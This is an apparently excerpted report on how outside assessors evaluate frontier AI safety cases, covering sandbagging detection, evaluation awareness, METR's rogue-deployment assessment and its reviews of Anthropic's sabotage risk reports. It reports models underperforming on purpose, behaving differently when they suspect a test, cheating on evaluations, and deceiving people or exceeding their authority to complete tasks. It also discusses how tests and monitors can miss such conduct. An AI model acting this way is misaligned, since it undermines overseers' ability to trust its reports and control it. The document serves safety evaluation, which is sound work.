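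After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team had classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly identified all three harmless models as sandbaggers. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, which enabled it to find the missed sandbagger. Its final score of two out of five was slightly worse than expected from random guessing.

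Removing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement after training was not a reliable sign of sandbagging. This hardly matters for an inability argument, which is about what the model could do. The assessor can use the higher score without deciding why the original one was lower. The reason does matter for a claim that the model is trustworthy, because deliberate underperformance would count against that claim even if the hidden ability were harmless.

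The remedy needs someone to supply a correct answer of the kind the test requires, because training on examples from other tests didn't work. Such an answer may not exist for a task no human can yet do, and may be too dangerous to write for a weapons task. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for reasons of its own. They worked with only one base model and one team of detectives, so their results don't establish a general success rate.

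Reading current models' reasoning traces is still worthwhile. OpenAI says access to the traces has let outside assessors identify sandbagging they might otherwise have missed. The models in the AISI contest had learned to underperform directly, so there was no such clue.

### Evaluation awareness

Models can often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

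These figures are closer to an upper limit than a typical value, because a model that can spot a test when asked might not consider the question unprompted. Counting how often models mention a test in their reasoning gives a lower limit, since a model may notice and not say so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate of such remarks in its tests. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI-controlled robots, models said they suspected a test in 19% of the hazardous episodes that involved a single exchange and 6% of those in which they controlled the robot continuously. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of these cases.

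In the robot tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This may be because it behaves better when it suspects a test, or because the most obviously staged scenarios were also the most obviously dangerous and it would have been careful in those anyway. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but then decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

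Other evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers changed how strongly models represented being in a test. The models' behaviour shifted, but by different amounts and in different directions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which saying "this is a test" had little effect on what reasoning models did next. The effect probably depends on the model and the kind of test, so an assessor can't apply a standard correction.

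The assessor can measure how recognisable the tests are and report this next to the results, as Li and colleagues recommend. All the models they tested were more inclined to accept conversations written by Claude models as real, so the comparison should use real conversations from the same family as the model under test. The wording of the question also has to suit the model.

With access to a model's internals, an assessor can suppress its recognition that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. If a model misbehaves more when its awareness is suppressed, the original score made it look safer than it was. If its behaviour doesn't change, that is mildly reassuring, though the adjustment may have failed. Sometimes an assessor should give no opinion.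 At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. A successor that misbehaved much less wouldn't offer the same reassurance, because it might only have learned to avoid detection.

### Testing internal models at four companies

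METR had already tried a broader approach early in 2026, when it assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concerns the risk of a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which non-public facts METR could disclose, and then wrote the public report. METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

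To assess the agents' means, METR combined six benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

When assessing motive, METR gave little weight to artificial tests of a model's inclinations. It relied more on real incidents, many of which the companies had reported privately, and on cheating in its own tests. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent doing something egregious to gain long-term power. Using real incidents avoids part of the problem of evaluation awareness,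 but it works only if the companies notice and report them.

The evidence on opportunity included an adversarial check of one company's monitoring, which found weaknesses that METR thought current models would struggle to exploit. Confidential details of the models' architecture also showed, more firmly than any outside testing could have, that the most capable models couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

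METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it robust. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months, so the assessment needs to be repeated regularly.

This design is much more sensitive to hazard than a review of published documents. More capable agents would probably have done better in METR's challenges, and worse behaviour would probably have produced more incidents. But the design is harder for a second assessor to retrace, because METR's judgement combines very different kinds of evidence, some of it confidential, and there is no formula for getting from a list of incidents to a conclusion of "plausibly".

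METR acknowledges other weaknesses in the pilot. A company could withdraw without disclosure, so readers can't be sure that only four took part. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information, and METR flagged a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to the conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. No company had the right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

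Disclosure remained a source of tension in a later project. In November 2026 METR published an analysis of interviews with Anthropic staff and about 11 weeks of the company's internal data. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. There was some disagreement about this within METR's team, and Anthropic's redactions limited METR's ability to share more detailed estimates.

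## Weighing the argument and the tests together

METR reached its conclusion about rogue deployments by judgement, with no rule for how much each kind of evidence should count. Anyone assessing a safety case faces a similar problem. After reading the argument, auditing the developer's tests and perhaps running some new ones, the assessor has to decide how much confidence all the evidence justifies. A second test that finds no problem adds very little if both tests would have missed the same danger.

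### Multi-legged arguments

Safety engineers call an argument multi-legged if it supports a single claim by two or more separate routes. The case for Sizewell B's protection software was multi-legged.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, offer a simple theory of how much a second leg helps. Each leg consists of some evidence and the assumptions needed to get from that evidence to the claim. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that the assumptions are false, and that even if they are true, the evidence leaves a doubt of $\alpha$. If the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, then

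$$\text{doubt} \le \alpha(1-p) + p$$

If $\alpha$ and $p$ are both 10%, the doubt is 19% and the confidence is 81%. More evidence of the same kind reduces $\alpha$ but not $p$, so it can't raise confidence above 90%.

A second leg helps when the first leg's assumptions are false and its own are true. Let $r$ be the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. If two sound legs count as no more convincing than one, which is again cautious, then

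$$\text{doubt} \le \alpha(1-r) + r$$

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10%, because they are always false together | 81%, the same as with one leg |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1%, as if they were independent | 89.1% |

Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are often independent. If engineers discover that their tests didn't represent real use, they have probably misunderstood other things about the system too. Likewise, if an AI developer's hacking exercises turn out to be unrealistic, its list of likely attackers may be just as unreliable. Bloomfield and Littlewood also mention a study that found physicists were overconfident for over a century about how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light, even though groups all over the world were checking each other's work.

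Legs of different kinds are more likely to rest on different assumptions. In another of their examples, statistical testing alone gives 81% confidence and a mathematical proof gives 90%. Together they give 98.1% if the assumptions are independent. The nearest AI equivalent may be METR's use of confidential details about models' architecture alongside its behavioural tests. A model that deliberately underperforms on the tests can't change how much reasoning its architecture lets it do without writing anything down.

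### When good news lowers confidence

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies a more detailed model, in which an expert wants to know whether a protection system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. For one leg of the argument, testers run the system thousands of times and judge each response with an "oracle", a procedure for telling right responses from wrong ones. For the other leg, engineers verify the program against its specification. Either the oracle or the specification may be wrong, and people who misunderstood what the system should do may well have got both wrong.

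Under many of the beliefs Littlewood and Wright tried, adding a second leg reduces doubt. In one example, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%.

With other starting beliefs, passing every test can lower an expert's confidence in the system. In one example, confidence falls from 99.6% to 67% after the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure. The expert thinks that a system built to a correct specification fails about once in 2,500 demands, which is well within the claim but should still have produced about seven failures. Seeing none could mean that the system is better than expected or that the oracle is missing failures, and the expert's doubt about the oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. Because the expert also thinks that a bad oracle usually goes with a bad specification, and a bad specification with a bad system, this doubt lowers confidence in the system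 too.

Adding a leg can also lower confidence. In another example, an expert starts out 80% confident. A successful verification alone would raise that to 96.6%, and clean tests alone to 99.96%. With both, confidence is only 96.7%, so an expert who had already seen the clean tests would become less confident on learning that the program had also passed verification. This expert believes that almost every program has some fault, and that a faulty program almost never passes verification against a correct specification. A pass therefore suggests that the specification is wrong. If it is, the oracle probably contains the same mistake, and the clean tests are very weak evidence.

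Littlewood and Wright found these cases through a numerical search. They concede that some of the beliefs in the last case look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would ever reason their way to them. They also show that, in their model, tests without failures can't reduce confidence in a claim that the system never fails.

Still, a similar problem could easily arise with AI. Suppose a model known to be an excellent programmer solves none of 200 hacking exercises, including some that beginners can solve. A harmless model that skilled at programming would probably have solved a few. Broken tools or sandbagging would better explain the score of zero, and either could hide a dangerous model, so the assessor might have been more reassured if the model had solved a few of the easy exercises.

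### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that a developer claims its model can't break into a company's network without human help. Before looking at any tests, the assessor thinks the claim is 70% likely to be true. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a test result on that belief, and it is easiest to use with odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

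The developer's test comes out clean. A model that can't do these attacks would produce a clean result with probability 0.95, allowing for an occasional false alarm. A model that can do them would still produce one with probability 0.40, perhaps because the elicitation was weak. So the odds become

$$\frac{0.70}{0.30} \times \frac{0.95}{0.40} \approx 5.5$$

or 85% in favour of the claim.

The assessor then audits the test and finds that on some tasks the scoring program would have recorded a successful attack as a failure. The developer has deleted the transcripts, so nobody can rescore them. The assessor therefore raises the probability that a dangerous model would pass the test from 0.40 to 0.60, and confidence falls to 79%.

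Suppose instead that the scoring was fine, so confidence is back at 85%, and the assessor runs a new test, which the model also passes. A harmless model would again pass with probability 0.95. How much the new result raises confidence depends on the probability that a dangerous model that had passed the developer's test would pass this one too. That probability might be 0.50 if the assessor used much the same tasks, prompts and computing budget. It might be 0.15 if the assessor chose different tasks, fine-tuned the model and allowed far more computing power.

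| Evidence | Chance of the latest clean result if the claim is false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 70% |
| Developer's clean test | 0.40 | 85% |
| The same test after the audit finds mis-scored tasks | 0.60 | 79% |
| Developer's test, correctly scored, and a clean new test with the same weaknesses | 0.50 | 91% |
| Developer's test, correctly scored, and a clean new test without those weaknesses | 0.15 | 97% |

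The similar test removes less than half of the doubt that remained at 85% confidence, while the different test removes about four fifths. Rerunning the developer's exact test would remove none of it if the model behaves the same way every time.

The assessor learned from the audit how informative an existing result was. The audit revealed no new model behavior, and another assessor could find the same fault by inspecting the scoring program. The developer's test had appeared to catch 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, which gave a hazard sensitivity ($H$) of 0.55. The audit showed that $H$ was about 0.35.

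The new test produced fresh evidence about the model. If the model had completed an attack that counted against the claim, confidence would have dropped from 85% to about 25%. Such a test can also make up for a poor one. Even with the mis-scored tasks, a clean result on the new test would have brought confidence to 96%.

Checking the argument and the old tests also helps the assessor design the new test. An assessor who doesn't know the assumptions behind the developer's test may well repeat them, and spend the money on going from 85% to 91% when a better design could have reached 97%.

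The 97% is confidence that the model can't do this, so the remaining 3% is the chance that it can, not the chance of an attack. If it can, the harm still depends on who gets the model and what stops them.

### How far to trust the numbers

An assessor who had started at 50% instead of 70% would have finished at 82% with the similar test and 94% with the different one. Assessors have no agreed way to choose the starting figure. The other inputs are almost as uncertain, because nobody has a large set of models known to be dangerous for measuring how often a test misses one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues accept in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that expert judgement will probably always play an important part in cases like these.

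More elaborate methods need more judgements of this sort. One represents the whole argument as a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked probabilities. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes how the user supplies a probability for each piece of evidence and decides, at each step of the argument, how the lower claims combine, how much each one matters, and how much uncertainty they leave unexplained. A safety case with 100 steps would need several hundred guesses. Littlewood and Wright used a network of this kind with only six variables, and its behaviour still surprised them. They regard this as a strong warning against naively trusting the output of such networks.

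Practitioners are mostly unconvinced by numerical methods for assessing confidence in safety cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews with 19 people about how they gain this confidence. Thirteen viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. The paper also cites a study by Graydon and Holloway, who found that proposed methods could give implausible results and that their inventors usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing whether they worked.

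Another difficulty is that pieces of evidence may depend on each other. In the worked example, the whole difference between 91% and 97% comes from a guess about how far two tests overlap. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes accumulating independent evidence and averaging dependent evidence. It also separates disbelief from uncertainty, so that an untested claim doesn't look like one with evidence against it. This is an improvement, but someone still has to decide which evidence is independent. The assessors of DeepMind's scheming case gave verbal grades instead of likelihoods partly because their evidence overlapped.

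No calculation of this kind covers a hazard that nobody has thought of. The 97% applies to breaking into company networks, and a model that can't do that might still help someone cause harm in a way nobody has listed. Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem with the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, which relies on monitoring to handle novel attacks. Monitoring might miss one, so someone should estimate the remaining risk, but it is hard to estimate the damage from an attack that nobody can describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, with an argument that the damage would be tolerable even if an unexpected attack got through.

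### Seven numbers for one small claim

Barrett and colleagues also tried out the arithmetic of Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett later used to review DeepMind's case. They expanded the template's branch on novel attacks into an invented argument that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The argument allows one day for detecting the attack, five for revising the safety case and one for shutting down the model. Each step has one probability that the evidence supports it and another for the side-claim that this evidence is good enough. A seventh probability covers the assumption that the steps follow one another without delay.

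For illustration, they set the seven numbers between 60% and 90%. Multiplying them, which assumes that they are independent, gives the whole argument a confidence of about 17%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, which here come to 150%, so confidence is zero. To get 95% by multiplication with seven equal numbers, each has to satisfy

$$p^7 = 0.95, \qquad p \approx 0.993$$

The method that adds up doubts requires almost the same figure. It is hard to imagine being 99.3% sure that executives would take a profitable model offline within a day, and this is only one part of a full safety case.

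The arithmetic also penalises careful authors, because splitting a vague claim into five precise ones, each with a little doubt, gives a lower total than leaving it vague. Assurance 2.0 lets users correct for this by hand, but then the result depends on judgement again. Its inventors, Bloomfield and Rushby, say the totals mean little in themselves and are mainly useful for comparisons. In the example, clearing up a doubt about detection would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while clearing up a doubt about the shutdown would raise it only to 20%. If the two take similar effort, the developer should start with detection.

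To make the inputs less subjective, Barrett and colleagues tried replacing human experts with AI. They gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold, and could revise its answers over up to five rounds after seeing a summary of all the copies' answers. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the defeaters, and 19% for the eighth, that the model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. Repeating the process changed the answers by only a few percentage points.

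Barrett and colleagues value this reproducibility, and another assessor could retrace the procedure. But 50 copies of one model are like an argument with 50 legs that all rest on the same training data, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The researchers checked the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and the method's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's own. However, anyone can look up the answers to those questions afterwards, which isn't true of most defeaters.

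### Resolving doubts instead of adding them up

Assurance 2.0 treats such totals as secondary. The assessor first checks whether the argument is sound, then whether every defeater has an answer, and finally whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

The argument is sound only if each conclusion follows from the claims beneath it and the evidence at the bottom is weighty enough to treat those claims as true. Weight means how much the evidence changed the assessor's belief. If an assessor was 94% sure of a claim before a test and 95% sure afterwards, the test added little weight, even though the final confidence is high. A second piece of evidence adds the most weight when, even given the first, it would be surprising if the claim were false. In the worked example, the different test fits this description better than the similar one. Bloomfield and Rushby set no general threshold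 for weight, so assessors need to choose one that suits the stakes, preferably before they see the results.

An unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks, and every claim above it, unsupported. Under this rule, the mis-scored tasks would block the safety case rather than lower confidence from 85% to 79%. The developer would have to fix the scoring and repeat the test, or find other evidence. Blocking the case seems better for a release decision, since a busy board could easily dismiss a six-point drop. The drawback is that trivial objections also block the case until someone resolves them, and a determined critic can raise a great many.

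The assessors in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* followed this order. They didn't try to estimate overall confidence because so many defeaters were still open. They advise assessors to decide for themselves which parts of a case are weakest before asking the developer the same question.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether resolving a defeater should restore the earlier confidence or raise it above that level. In Bayesian terms, the answer depends on what the assessor had already allowed for. If the 0.40 in the worked example included some suspicion of bad scoring, finding the scoring correct should lower it, perhaps to 0.35, which would raise confidence from 85% to 86%. If the assessor had never considered the scoring, discovering a possible fault and then ruling it out should leave confidence roughly where it was.

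### Recording the doubts that remain

Some doubts remain after the argument review and testing. Assurance 2.0 calls them residual doubts and requires someone to assess the risk from each and explicitly accept it. They should be minor, because a serious doubt is still a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish doubts about the logic, doubts about the evidence, and doubts about whether a logically valid step makes sense in the setting where people will use the system. Barrett and colleagues would add doubts about the outside world, which the developer can't control, such as whether attackers might get better tools.

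Small doubts can add up. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) suggest in *Assurance 2.0* that 15 to 25 claims that each deserve high confidence may together deserve only medium confidence. They also want developers to manage minor concerns that affect several pieces of evidence at once. It therefore makes sense to record residual doubts by the assumption behind them rather than by test. Otherwise, if ten tests all assume the model wasn't sandbagging, the same doubt might be recorded as minor ten times, even though it could undermine all ten tests.

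In the worked example, part of the record might look like this:

| Residual doubt | Evidence that depends on it | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| The model may have underperformed on purpose, although fine-tuning brought out no further ability | Both tests | Signs of sandbagging in this model or a close relative |
| Attackers may be able to afford more attempts than the assessor made | Both tests | A large fall in the cost of running the model |
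| Company networks may have weaknesses that the test networks lacked | The assessor's test | A real break-in by a method that neither test covered |

A record like this shows a board what it would be accepting, which a figure of 97% doesn't. The figure could still appear beside the record, with the assumptions used to calculate it.

Bloomfield and Rushby also propose a "sentencing statement", in which the assessor gives a judgement on the claim and the grounds for it. As Barrett and colleagues present it, the assessor confirms that they understand the system and the decision, can follow the reasoning from evidence to claim, and have looked for doubts and for their own biases. The assessor also identifies what evidence could disprove the claim. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving executives a chart that separately rates the evidence, the argument, the agreement among outside parties and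 the numerical confidence. In their example, the numerical confidence is low, and they expect a decision-maker to ask why.

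## Wording the verdict

A board can use a record of residual doubts to decide about a release, but other readers, including the next assessor, also need a verdict they can check. Railway assessment reports and nuclear inspectors' ratings have a set form, but AI assessors haven't agreed on one yet. Some of their most detailed verdicts are in the reviews METR wrote of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026.

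### What the verdict has to state

A second assessor can retrace a verdict only if it includes the following:

- The version judged. Anthropic revised its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 during METR's review, so "METR agrees with the report" could refer to the text of 11 February or the text of 3 March.
- The criteria. METR rates each claim on whether Anthropic explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it.
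- What the assessor saw and didn't see. At the top of its report on rogue deployments, METR gives the dates of the assessment and states that, apart from exceptions it notes, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions.
- What the assessor sampled. "We read 300 transcripts" means little unless readers know how many there were and who chose the 300.
- The conclusion, and how sure the assessor is. Financial auditors have standard terms for this, "reasonable assurance" and "limited assurance", but an AI assessor has to spell it out.
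- What would change the conclusion. METR objected that the Opus 4.6 report lacked a condition that Anthropic had included in 2025, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. If one did, Claude might have better opportunities for sabotage there than at Anthropic.

The verdict should also distinguish what the assessor inspected from what the developer told them. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more effective computing power it had used to train its newer models. METR reported that it couldn't directly verify the estimates.

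### A true conclusion can have a bad case

Suppose a developer claims in its safety case that its model can't design a virus, and the only evidence it offers is that five employees think so. An assessor who has run good tests may know that the claim is true, but the safety case still doesn't show it.

"The conclusion is right" and "the case supports the conclusion" are therefore separate verdicts that matter for different decisions. The first bears on whether this model is safe to release, and the second on whether the developer's way of making the case would reveal a dangerous model. If it wouldn't, the same five employees may be wrong about the next model and just as confident.

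METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three of its reviews, but its view of the supporting evidence varied a great deal.

### The pilot sabotage report

Anthropic wrote its first sabotage report in summer 2025 as practice for possible future obligations under its scaling policy, according to the announcement, *Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report*. The company argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It made three supporting claims:

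- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning when it works on complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, samples of data from the alignment tests, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for autonomy. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4.

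METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that the company hadn't trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability, and that it hadn't penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception. METR planned to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, and Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack. By the time of publication, METR had managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. One employee is a very small sample, but because METR reported that it had interviewed only one, readers can discount the result accordingly.

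The follow-up questions exposed one important mistake. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out, which would make its written reasoning a poor guide to its intentions. Anthropic first answered that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An assessor who worked only from the published text would probably have missed the mistake.

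Anthropic also asked METR to comment on its redactions. METR considered how much text they covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether the company's interests outweighed the public's, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions reasonable. The ones that mattered to its assessment concerned the computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note to the public report about the information it had shared on these points.

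METR thought the evidence, taken together, was rigorous enough to support the conclusion. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might do some misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down, and the tests might not reveal it. METR considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered a more capable model and took about three weeks. The assessors again saw the unredacted text and a draft of the internal team's review, and they asked Anthropic about more than two dozen points.

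Anthropic had redacted five passages, saying that publishing them would either increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial information without enough public benefit. METR accepted all five redactions but had minor objections to the labels. One passage withheld as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside. None of the redacted text greatly influenced METR's conclusions.

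METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about one of the four supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It had two major objections to the evidence:

- The alignment tests might not be sensitive enough. METR expected models to recognise the artificial scenarios, and it knew of misbehaviour that the tests hadn't caught. In its own time-horizon tests it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't looked for cheating in the same way both times.
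- Anthropic offered little evidence of the limits of what the model could do on its own. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

A single overall rating can't show that new information eased one concern and raised another. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

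METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable, but a lack of incidents is weaker evidence against sabotage than against most risks, because a successful saboteur wouldn't cause a visible incident straight away.

### A survey of 16 people

The same survey was central to a third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). It concerns Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on its staff's opinions. It asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest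 improvements to the software around it.

METR received the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, an internal review, and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI research. This time Anthropic didn't ask it to comment on specific redactions. METR found several problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people could all choose it and each believe that the chance was 40%.
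- Five people initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, which could have put pressure on them to sound less worried.
- The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have steered people towards a reassuring answer.
- METR's earlier experiments on programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work.

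The argument built on the survey also had gaps. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields without arguing that dangerous automation would come first in AI research. It also treated the absence of full automation as enough to show that the risk was low. METR replied that AI could greatly speed up progress by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

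METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own evaluations, and because after months of public use nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field.

Some invented numbers show how these verdicts come apart. Suppose the report alone leaves an assessor 70% confident in the claim, and that months without such news are ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become

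$$\frac{0.70}{0.30} \times 10 \approx 23$$

or about 96% in favour. A board that hears only "96%" won't know that the developer's own case got as far as 70%. This matters because Anthropic didn't have those months of public use when it released the model. It won't have them when it releases the next one either.

METR's written summary makes the distinction clearly, but its ratings don't. These are the ratings for the main conclusion of each report, taking the updated version of the 2026 reviews:

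| Report | Reasoning | Information | METR's view of the conclusion | METR's view of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Significant issues | Significant issues | Agree | Rigorous enough in total |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage, March 2026 | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree | Several weak subclaims |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree | Inadequate |

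In the pilot, METR labelled significant issues "non-critical". A reader who saw only the ratings would think the pilot had the weakest case of the three, but METR thought the May report did. The ratings give this impression because METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the conclusion. Once outside evidence had persuaded METR that the conclusion was right, no flaw in the report could count as critical. METR acknowledges that it would probably have used the label if it had had neither the outside evidence nor a good answer from Anthropic. A separate rating for whether the evidence in the report establishes the claim would solve the problem.

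### When the developer revises the report

Anthropic addressed many of METR's objections by changing its reports. This improved the reports but made it less clear what METR's verdicts applied to.

For the pilot, METR published one review, which covered the last version of the report it received. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one lists 9 and 3. Readers can see that the report improved, but they can't see most of its earlier problems.

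METR published a review of each version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for the 3 March version lists the objections that no longer applied: two significant, six minor, and one already settled in private correspondence. In the February version, for example, Anthropic assumed that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning. METR objected that they could also arise in other stages of training. After the revision, METR dropped the objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce such goals. Its rating of the main conclusion stayed the same.

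METR (2026) recommends that people read the review of the original version. ONR likewise rates the version of a case that the operator submitted. A board deciding on a release mainly needs a verdict on the latest version, but someone deciding how far to trust the developer's next report needs to know what the developer missed before an outsider pointed it out. Publishing both reviews, as METR did, serves both readers.

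An assessor can also drop an issue when the evidence hasn't changed. In its summary of the original May review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for writing that none of the 16 survey participants believed the model met the threshold, when one of them had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, so it left both issues out of its updated review. The survey was no more informative than before, and METR still found the evidence inadequate. An assessor should therefore record why it dropped each issue, because better wording does much less for safety than a new test.

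Anthropic resolved other issues by answering METR privately. METR had been concerned about whether Anthropic's training rewarded models for seeking power. It downgraded this issue from significant to minor after Anthropic gave it more information about automated scans of the training environments and human checks of the results. METR marks such cases so readers know that private information changed its assessment, but another assessor would need the same answers from Anthropic to retrace METR's reasoning.

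METR wrote its updated reviews before Anthropic had published the revised reports, and promised another update if the public text differed in any important way. A verdict should identify the exact file it covers. A date may be enough, but a cryptographic hash is better because it is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the file.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the 2026 reviews, but it didn't. METR was free to say that it was reviewing the reports, so people would probably have noticed if a review had never appeared. Under the terms announced in October, Anthropic no longer has a veto over METR's findings.

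### Would another assessor agree?

Two competent assessors who agreed on all the facts could have reached opposite verdicts on the February report. One who counted outside evidence would have written that the risk was very low, while one who judged only Anthropic's submission would have written that the company had failed to show this. The parties should therefore agree in advance whether outside evidence counts, and the verdict should state what they agreed.

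Verdicts also depend on the reviewer's access to information. In March, METR treated Anthropic's description of the survey as a minor issue and wrote that all five worried employees had changed their answers after the follow-up. By May it had learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered, so it rated the misleading summary a significant issue.

Agreement between two assessors is less informative if one has read the other's work. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes the reviews by METR and by Anthropic's internal team as independent. But METR saw a draft of the internal review near the start of its own, so the internal team's judgements may have influenced METR's.

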